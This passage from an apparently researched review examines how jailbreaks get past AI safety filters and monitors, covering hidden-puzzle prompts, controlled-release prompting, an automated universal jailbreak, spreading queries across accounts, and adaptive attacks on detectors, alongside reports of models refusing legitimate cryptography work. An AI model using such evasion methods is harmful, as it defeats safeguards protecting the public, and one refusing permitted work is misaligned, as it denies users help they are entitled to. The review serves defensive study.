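that is, the remainder after dividing *r*^(2^*t*) by *n*. Anyone who does not know the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row. The creator can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, everyone else needs ten squarings, while the creator works out that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets 2⁴ = 16. In practice the primes are enormous and *t* is very large.

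The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string. The attacker then runs a text-generating program, using this string in place of the random numbers it needs to choose between likely next words. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt with the request hidden in its choice of words. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that recovers the string, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that lacks the time for the *t* squarings needed to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

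### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues accept that the one they constructed may be contrived. No developer would deliberately build a model that searches its prompts for puzzles. They argue that cryptographers have often seen weaknesses that looked artificial prove to be real. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

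The theorem is also about the worst case. A filter could fail against this one attacker and still stop nearly everyone else, which is enough for many developers.

The main version of the theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. Formally, it covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, where *t* is the model's running time and *ε* is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If *ε* were ½ and the model took a million steps, the theorem would, ignoring constants, cover filters limited to well under a thousand steps. It would not cover a filter that used a tenth of the model's time. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result as applying to any safety system with fewer computing resources than the model, which is more than Ball and colleagues proved. They also have versions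 that cover much slower filters. Those versions require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish an encryption key for attackers to use, which fits a sabotaged model better than an ordinary jailbreak.

The prompt theorem also doesn't cover filters on outputs. The constructed model answers the hidden request as it would answer an open one, so an output filter could still catch the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for outputs, which applies even to filters that run longer than the model. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones.

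The proof relies on a definition of harm chosen to produce this result, under which an output is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful message inside. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this definition classes outputs as harmful even when the prompts were innocent. The proof is a reason to worry about harms that nobody can recognise, such as a subtly discriminatory business plan. It is less relevant to instructions for a weapon, which an attacker needs to be able to read. Ball and colleagues themselves note that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

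The cryptographic assumption is less of a weak point, but it is not certain. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers would break the squaring puzzle and mention newer puzzles that might survive. Ben-Sasson (2026) recounts in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic has since announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems meant to withstand quantum computers. A shortcut to one of these puzzles would help a filter only if the filter could run it within its small computing budget.

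Ordinary models appear to have a similar weakness in practice. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) used only public chat interfaces to send requests that the main model had time to decipher but a fast guard did not. They obtained forbidden output for all 12 harmful requests on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and for 11 on Mistral's Le Chat.

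Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has no formal connection to the theorem, and that a guard could learn to recognise any particular disguise. But their tests of 14 open guards suggest that time was the obstacle. A guard built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 detected all of these attacks, but it took 70 times as long as fast classifiers. A guard that could catch an attack may therefore miss it because the developer has to limit how long it runs.

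### When the filter lacks information

An earlier result applies to filters of any speed. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, assume that a model can make any reversible change to its reply that a user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse it. If a model has only four possible replies, A to D, and only D is forbidden, a user can ask it to swap A and D, so that "A" conveys the forbidden content. The user could also swap D with B or C. A filter that sees only the reply, and must never let forbidden content through, therefore has to block all four.

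Extra computing power does not help here, because the reply lacks the information the filter needs. In Ball and colleagues' prompt theorem, by contrast, the prompt contains the information, but the filter has no time to extract it.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter cannot always work out the change by reading the request as well, even though the user has to describe it somewhere. The request may contain a program, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no method can predict the relevant behaviour of every possible program. They accept that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also refuse requests it cannot interpret, although that will block some harmless ones.

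Disguises also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. If later models follow complicated instructions more reliably, they may lose less accuracy, and the assumption behind Glukhov and colleagues' theorem will be closer to true.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone asks for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations. Each part has innocent uses, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise the requests, and a filter that judges one conversation at a time has no reason to block them. The attacker still has to know how to fit the parts together, which makes the method less useful to a novice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as an ordinary security problem, by controlling who has access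 and monitoring what users do over time.

### The cost of a guard that keeps up

A developer could try to meet the parity argument by making the guard as powerful as the model. The extra cost is roughly

added cost = (*G* ÷ *M*) × *s*

where *G* is the computation the guard uses on an exchange, *M* is the computation the model uses, and *s* is the share of traffic the guard screens.

| Guard's computation relative to the model's | Share of traffic screened | Added cost |
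|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A guard as large as the model it protects doubles the computation needed if it screens everything, so the same machines can serve only half as many users. With one such guard on requests and another on replies, they can serve a third as many as they could with no guard.

Suppose each new model uses ten times as much computation as the last. A guard of fixed size that adds 25% to the cost of the first model adds only 2.5% to the second and 0.25% to the third, but the gap in capability between model and guard widens each time. A guard that grows to match each model adds 100% every time, which is expensive but not a growing share of the total cost. Greater capability would make the cost impractical only if the guard had to grow faster than the model, or if competition made developers less willing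 to pay.

Defences already use a good deal of computation. The first prototype in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* study protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with guards that Anthropic had made from the same model. Anthropic later switched to a smaller model, which cut the added computation to the 23.7% mentioned earlier. The same study compared classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate, so a developer who saves computation by using a smaller guard gives up some protection. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its launches, or 19% on top of the computation used for everything else.

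Giving a filter a larger budget does not always make it more effective. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several filters at increasing budgets. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model. However, they relied heavily on keywords both to filter replies and to judge which were harmful, so the plateau may reflect their method more than a limit of filters in general.

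The best reply to the cost argument is to reduce *s*. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a guard that needs little compute to decide which exchanges a second, more compute-intensive guard should examine. The parity argument then applies to the first guard, because an attack that it fails to recognise never reaches the second. A probe is a promising choice for the first guard, since it adds almost no compute and reads the states of the model it protects. Delay is a separate problem, which OpenAI sometimes deals with by running its reasoning guard in the background while the user receives an answer, and it can intervene later.

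### When harmful and harmless requests look the same

Even with unlimited computing power, a filter can use only the information it receives. A filter that is given only the text must treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner alike if they type the same question. If 1,000 people ask the same expert question and five of them intend harm, the filter must either block all 1,000 or answer them all, because reading the text more accurately would not separate the five from the rest.

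This problem may grow with capability, because expert work is often useful for both attack and defence. A model limited to school chemistry is little help to a weapon maker, so the developer can let it answer almost any chemistry question. Once the model can do a specialist's work, the developer has to decide who should get that help. False positives already cluster in technical subjects. In the original *Constitutional Classifiers* study, wrongly blocked requests increased more noticeably for chemistry than for general traffic, and Fable 5's users also had biology requests wrongly blocked.

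Cryptography is a recent example. Researchers test the codes that protect communications by trying to break them, and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that this makes the codes stronger. An intruder would want much the same help from a model as these researchers do. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that leading models have begun to refuse ordinary academic work in cryptography, including some requests they would have helped with weeks earlier. The change came after AI found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

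The refusals fit the argument, since greater capability led to more blocking of legitimate work. But they do not prove that legitimate and harmful requests cannot be separated. Developers were reacting quickly to a possible emergency, and a classifier with more careful rules might block fewer legitimate requests.

Some expert requests are also much less ambiguous than others. Anthropic's rules for its chemical weapons classifiers allow questions about common medicines and household chemicals, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in larger amounts. Few people have a legitimate need to ask a chatbot for help with the forbidden tasks. A series of requests can also reveal a user's purpose when no single request would.

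When an attacker and a legitimate user send the same text, the developer needs other information. It could verify a user's profession or employer and give approved researchers wider access, or look at an account's history, much as Glukhov and colleagues recommend. These measures can distinguish between users who ask identical questions, but they add work for the developer and reduce users' privacy. They also leave out legitimate researchers who have no institution to vouch for them, and an attacker who steals or borrows an approved account gets the wider access too.

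## The case that purpose-built classifiers protect well enough

A filter for one area of harm needs a narrower definition than a generic one, and it can be stricter. Most people who use a chatbot for homework, code or recipes never write anything that looks like a request for help with a nerve agent, so a chemical weapons filter can be strict without blocking their requests. Defenders of purpose-built classifiers argue that a few layers of such filters, with staff who watch for attacks and fix gaps, make the most serious misuse hard enough. Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, now in their second generation.

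### From written rules to a trained filter

A constitution, in this setting, is a list of rules in ordinary language about what a classifier should allow and what it should block. One example from Anthropic permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who described the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found the list of permitted subjects essential for keeping false positives down, because it helps the classifier learn where the boundary lies. The developer then turns the rules into a filter:

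1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, and writes replies to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The developer adds a large pool of harmless requests and replies.
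4. The developer trains two language models on the whole collection. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the reply.

Rando and colleagues objected that people cannot write new attacks fast enough to train on. Machine-written examples make up some of the shortfall, although they still derive from known techniques. When a new danger emerges, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate a new training set.

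The output classifier does not wait for the complete answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the reply when the estimate crosses a threshold. In simplified form, training minimises

sum over *t* of error(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. Because every token counts towards the sum, the classifier does best by recognising a harmful reply early.

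Classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. The attack success rate was 16% on a model with no safeguards and 14% on one with safety training. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filter.

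### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that get detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of questions in one area of harm, such as chemical weapons. They chose this target because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs many correct steps and cannot tell when one of them is wrong.

Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used the same 60%, taken from their most successful attacker, in a slightly more elaborate model that they describe as illustrative. The calculation assumes that success on each step is independent, but a trick that works once will often work again. It also applies only to novices, because an expert who already knows nine of the steps needs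 just one answer and has a 60% chance of getting it.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps.

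The prototype's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The much better figures that people usually quote come from a later version, not the system in the long human test. That version used smaller classifiers and had rules only about chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the model's without classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The later version needed 23.7% more computation, and it cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

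Anthropic next opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight, and then four people did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed were less detailed on average than an unguarded model's, although participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

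Fifty hours is a serious obstacle to a casual attacker but not to a determined one. A real attacker would probably need longer, because the participants could use a program to check whether each answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do with a commercial service.

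### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. Some attackers scattered a request through other material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its reply so that the output classifier, which had no access to the request, did not flag it. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted the second problem.

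In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then the reply alongside it as the model writes. A disguised reply is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise. They then built two versions that use less compute, and invited people to attack all of them for rewards of up to $35,000.

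The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
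| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Attackers found four ways to make the oldest design answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one such way past the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody got all eight answers from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and attackers took 30 hours to find its only high-risk vulnerability.

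The improvement over the oldest design is plausible, but the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, and the classifiers guarded different models.

The refusal rate is more reliable because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team ran the final system in the background and recorded what it would have refused. The rate was 0.05%, or 500 in every million requests, and some of those refusals were justified. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first study. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%.

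### How two-stage screening saves computation

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced, so in the later versions a small first stage screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

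If the first stage costs *a* per exchange, the second costs *b*, and the first stage passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

*a* + *e* × *b*

In this example, the large classifier uses three units of compute per exchange, a small one uses one, and a probe uses almost none. These proportions are close to those of the real systems.

| Design | First stage, 1,000 exchanges | Second stage | Total |
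|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | none | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Small classifier passes on 10% | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 1,300 |
| Probe passes on 5.5% | about 0 | 55 × 3 = 165 | 165 |

In the middle row, the small classifier uses most of the compute because it processes everything. Replacing it with a probe cuts the total by a factor of eight, the same saving that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

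The probe multiplies the model's internal states by learned weights to produce a score at each token, then averages recent scores so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm.

Training the probe is harder than it sounds, because the label covers the whole exchange and a harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position *t* a weight proportional to

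exp(score at *t*)

Training gives the most weight to positions where the probe already gives a high harm score, and very little to harmless openings. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

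Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses one-fortieth of the computation of their single exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding of the four designs. It uses about 3.5% of the computation of the older pair of classifiers. The savings come partly from two-stage screening and partly from newer models and more efficient processing. Anthropic estimates that, for traffic to Claude Opus 4, the system adds about 1% to the model's own computation.

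The probe results also suggest that a narrow subject helps. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attempts by human attackers succeeded, and the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The generic detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, which also read internal states, caught at most 42% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The two tests are not directly comparable, because some of the 7,000 attempts may have failed without any filter and Anthropic had far more training data. But the gap is wide enough that the narrower subject probably explains part of it.

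### Repairing a filter after an attack

One person may need 50 hours to find a jailbreak that the next person can copy in a minute. The protection from that delay depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a jailbreak a developer needs to defend against it. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreak techniques, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example aimed at other harmful requests, and retrained an input filter on them. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks that used the same techniques, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the filter had not seen. The average attack success rate after retraining was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set.

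Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2, a generic filter, so rapid repair is not limited to filters for a narrow subject. However, it depends on attackers not adapting to the repair. Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained filter directly, although retraining failed against direct attack in the purple experiment. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the repair procedure may be able to design attacks that get around it.

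They also assume that the developer can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they warn against relying on repair alone where a single leaked answer could cause great harm. Anthropic argues that one answer is usually not enough for a weapons project. It expects an unskilled attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. A repair that fast would interrupt a three-month project. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough.

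To find jailbreaks, Anthropic pays people to report them, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and rechecks conversations with larger classifiers that would be too slow to run live. It recently gave Claude Fable 5 a new classifier, which blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This shows that the company closed a known gap, but it is little evidence that the classifier would stop new techniques.

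### The break of February 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The attacker had only black-box access. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. It raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with further prompting. The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contains.

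The low price is misleading because UK AISI spent months developing the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The institute withheld some details of the method, and both companies have since added protections against it. But the research only has to be done once, and if someone published a working program, other attackers would need only the money and the queries.

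The break is some indirect evidence for the sceptics' claim that generic defences give little protection. It does not test that claim directly, because Anthropic's classifiers are not generic. But a generic filter defines harm more vaguely, so it is unlikely to be harder to break at a tolerable false positive rate.

UK AISI's break of the constitutional classifiers refutes the strongest form of the opposing view, that a good enough classifier can keep out any attacker by itself. It is weaker evidence against the more modest view that purpose-built classifiers make attacks much harder. UK AISI used 660,000 queries, whereas when Nasr and colleagues attacked an agent with generic defences, a typical success took between 14 and 46. These figures are not directly comparable, because UK AISI's queries produced a jailbreak that worked on many questions, while each of the other successes was a single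 prompt injection. Even allowing for that difference, the constitutional classifiers were much harder to break.

Defenders might reply that the same method can produce classifiers for different harms, so a developer could cover every serious harm by building a narrow classifier for each. The added computation would be manageable if they all used probes, but false positives are a greater difficulty. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38-point increase in refusals for the chemical rules. The second generation brought refusals down to 0.05% across the same four areas, so good design can prevent many of the false positives that wider coverage adds. But these weapons are a favourable case, and a similar classifier for computer security would probably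 block far more legitimate work.

### Monitoring across many requests

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop this kind of attack, because the program can search again. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. An attack that needs 660,000 queries, a large share of which the classifier blocks, is easy to spot this way. UK AISI ran its attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and says the repeated blocks would probably have got ordinary accounts banned.

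Attackers can respond by spreading their queries across many accounts. If a developer suspended any account after 1,000 suspicious queries, an attacker would need at least 660 accounts to send all its queries. Buying and managing these accounts costs money and creates further signs of abuse, such as shared payment details, but it would not stop a well-funded group. The developer would then have to recognise that the accounts belong together, which may be as hard as grouping similar requests has proved.

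Anthropic is trying to automate more of this work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses, after each reply, whether the conversation involved misuse. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds little computation. The monitor is also as capable as the model it monitors, which partly answers the parity argument. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

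These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may have missed some misuse. A prompt that misleads the model about a request might also distort its assessment. The assessment comes after the reply, so it helps the company find and suspend attackers but does not stop the first harmful answer. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking users but is easier to tolerate if the system only selects conversations for review.

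Monitoring over time requires records, and some business customers do not allow Anthropic to keep any. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 the company began a public trial of a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate patterns across users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks.

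Classifiers and monitoring also have to be switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that disabled both the biological weapons classifiers and their logs on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with models that lacked this protection. A later review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Users on these platforms didn't need a jailbreak, so no test of the classifiers' robustness would have revealed the gap.

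### Who ran the tests

Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, set the pass mark and ran most of the tests, but it has published results that reflect badly on its systems, including the universal jailbreak in the public challenge. In Anthropic's own test of the two-stage system, no participant in the reward programme got answers to all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI reports that it has broken the safeguards of every model it has tested, although some now take much more time and skill to break.

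Anthropic's recent work also suggests that its earlier human tests understated what a strong attacker can do. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the best human attacks on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions per classifier. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes took weeks or months. Anthropic knows its own classifiers better than an outsider would, and it has not said how complete the winning answers were. It can use the system to find and fix weaknesses before release, but an outsider with a comparable tool could search just as quickly.

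Anthropic says in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those its reward programmes can simulate. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

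## How far the tests of defences can be trusted

Two published tests of generic defences seem to contradict each other, but they can both be right because they involved different kinds of attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, from December 2025, reports that nearly every jailbreak technique it covers can be detected by at least one filter.

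### What the filter study measured

Earlier studies mostly attacked models on their own, although commercial services usually put filters around them. The December study included the filters. Its researchers paired each of 417 harmful requests, in ten categories, with a harmless request on the same topic, such as the history of bombs. They ran ten published attacks against seven models. Six filters checked the requests, and all except GradSafe also checked the replies.

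The table covers the six attacks that worked on GPT-4o more than a third of the time. The first column of figures gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack worked without a filter. The other columns give the share that each filter missed at every stage it checked.

| Attack | Worked with no filter | Missed by OpenAI's moderation tool | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by GradSafe | Missed by o3 |
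|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 50% | 48% | 47% | 4% |
| TAP | 41% | 35% | 28% | 21% | 2% |
| DrAttack | 36% | 50% | 17% | 90% | 3% |
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% | 39% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 23% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

An attack that a filter misses can still fail, because the model may refuse. So with a filter, the success rate can't exceed either the rate without one or the share of attacks the filter missed. For the CodeChameleon attack, the success rate falls from 71% to at most 13% with Llama Guard and at most 2% with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model the researchers used as a filter.

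PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, was on average the hardest of these attacks to catch, but it worked less often than CodeChameleon or ReNeLLM. The researchers report more generally that some advanced attacks escape the filters but lose some effectiveness.

Catching this many attacks came with false alarms. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%. These requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms. Checking one conversation with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent.

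The study's main limitation is that the researchers ran the ten attacks in their official versions, without adapting them to the six filters. They say a limited query budget kept them from making extensive attempts.

### Average attacks and best attacks

A static test usually gives an average over a list of attacks, but a real attacker can pick the most effective one. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, ran five known attacks against the small model Vicuna-7B with a perplexity filter in front of it. The filter cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 0% and made no difference to the other four. The average success rate fell from 70.8% to 52.4%, but an attacker who chose the best of the five would still succeed 79% of the time.

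Adaptive attackers can also develop new attacks, and how much this helps depends on how much effort they put in. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and the best adaptive attack on the same set of defences against prompt injection. The adaptive attack raised average attack success from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 points on another. Nasr and colleagues, who put far more effort into their attacks, found much larger gaps.

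The filter study is therefore good evidence that filters stop people who reuse published attacks, but it provides very little evidence on whether they stop people who examine the filter first.

### JBShield, tested twice

JBShield shows how much can depend on who designs the adaptive attack. It measures two signals in a model's internal states, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a request only when both are strong. Its designers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B.

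Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that test because the designers had neither described their attack in detail nor released the code. Derya and Sunar instead built their own attacks, with white-box access to the model and the detector. Attacks aimed only at the model's refusals succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. An attack that also took account of the detector had a 53.4% success rate. That rate excludes 12 of the 100 harmful requests, for which the search produced no candidate, so the attack worked on 47 of the 100.

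Recalibrating JBShield on different numbers of examples still left the attack with a success rate of between 43.6% and 64.1%. JBShield's second part is meant to steer the model back towards refusing, but the attack that had reached 53.4% still worked 30.7% of the time against it.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, RTV, which compares signals from three layers of the model with the patterns that ordinary requests produce. It caught all 164 attack prompts they tried from the JBShield experiments when set to flag about 5% of ordinary requests, and 81% of them when set to flag 1%. When they attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded 7% of the time and used about 13 times as much computation as before.

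RTV held up, but only in a test by its own designers on one small model. They stopped each search after 600 steps, and most searches used most of those steps, so longer searches might have found more. RTV also caught only 58% of PAIR's prompts, which are in fluent language, while JBShield caught 77%, so an attacker who knew this would have little need for the slow search against RTV.

### Four more detectors

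Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four other detectors that read internal states (HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and GradSafe) in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026). They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless requests and gave the attacker white-box access. They estimated how often an attack would both work and escape detection by multiplying its success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed. The estimates averaged 60% on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B.

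Multiplying in this way is exact only if a detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often. This condition doesn't matter for Vicuna, because all four detectors missed essentially every attack on it. GradSafe, which had caught 97% of Crescendo's prompts in the filter study, caught none of the attacks that targeted it on Vicuna.

The same team's detector, MTK, did much better, at 17% and 13%. However, MTK ranks a request's nearest neighbours among stored examples, and a ranking gives a search program no smooth signal to follow, so the team had to attack it through an approximation. Several image defences had looked strong for a similar reason until Athalye and colleagues broke them, so MTK's result needs an outside test before anyone relies on it.

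### What makes a test too harsh

These tests gave attackers advantages that most real attackers lack. The largest is white-box access, which lets them see the model's internal states. Companies that run their models on their own servers don't give users this access. People who download an open model have it, but they can leave the detector off instead of evading it. White-box results therefore matter mainly for attackers who practise on an open copy and then try the attack on a hosted service.

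Attackers also have an advantage when a detector returns a confidence score, because they can see whether each change helped. A commercial service usually returns only an answer or a refusal.

Nasr and colleagues also deliberately assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for cryptography, but a developer who mainly wants to deter casual misuse could accept a weaker one.

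Most experiments also leave out account bans, which are a real obstacle for attackers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers only open models, partly because companies frequently suspended the researchers' accounts for submitting harmful requests. Many of the models tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and none of the other safeguards of a commercial service.

Mo and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks is "often too demanding" and that developers should aim to resist attackers who can't see the defence. But not all of the failures depend on white-box access, since people with only a chat window got past Circuit Breakers on about half of the harmful requests they tried.

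### What makes a test too kind

A defence looks stronger than it is when it is tested only against known attacks, a narrow range of attacks, or attackers with small budgets. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines defences that alter or screen the user's input. For all six models it covers, results from single-message attacks did not predict results from longer conversations. Every single-message defence also made at least one attack more successful, which an average can hide. The largest effect in the study was an increase of this kind.

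Researchers can also help a defence by accident. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending on which text the researchers let it read during scoring. The attack, prompts and grader were the same in both cases. A stronger attack would not have exposed this error.

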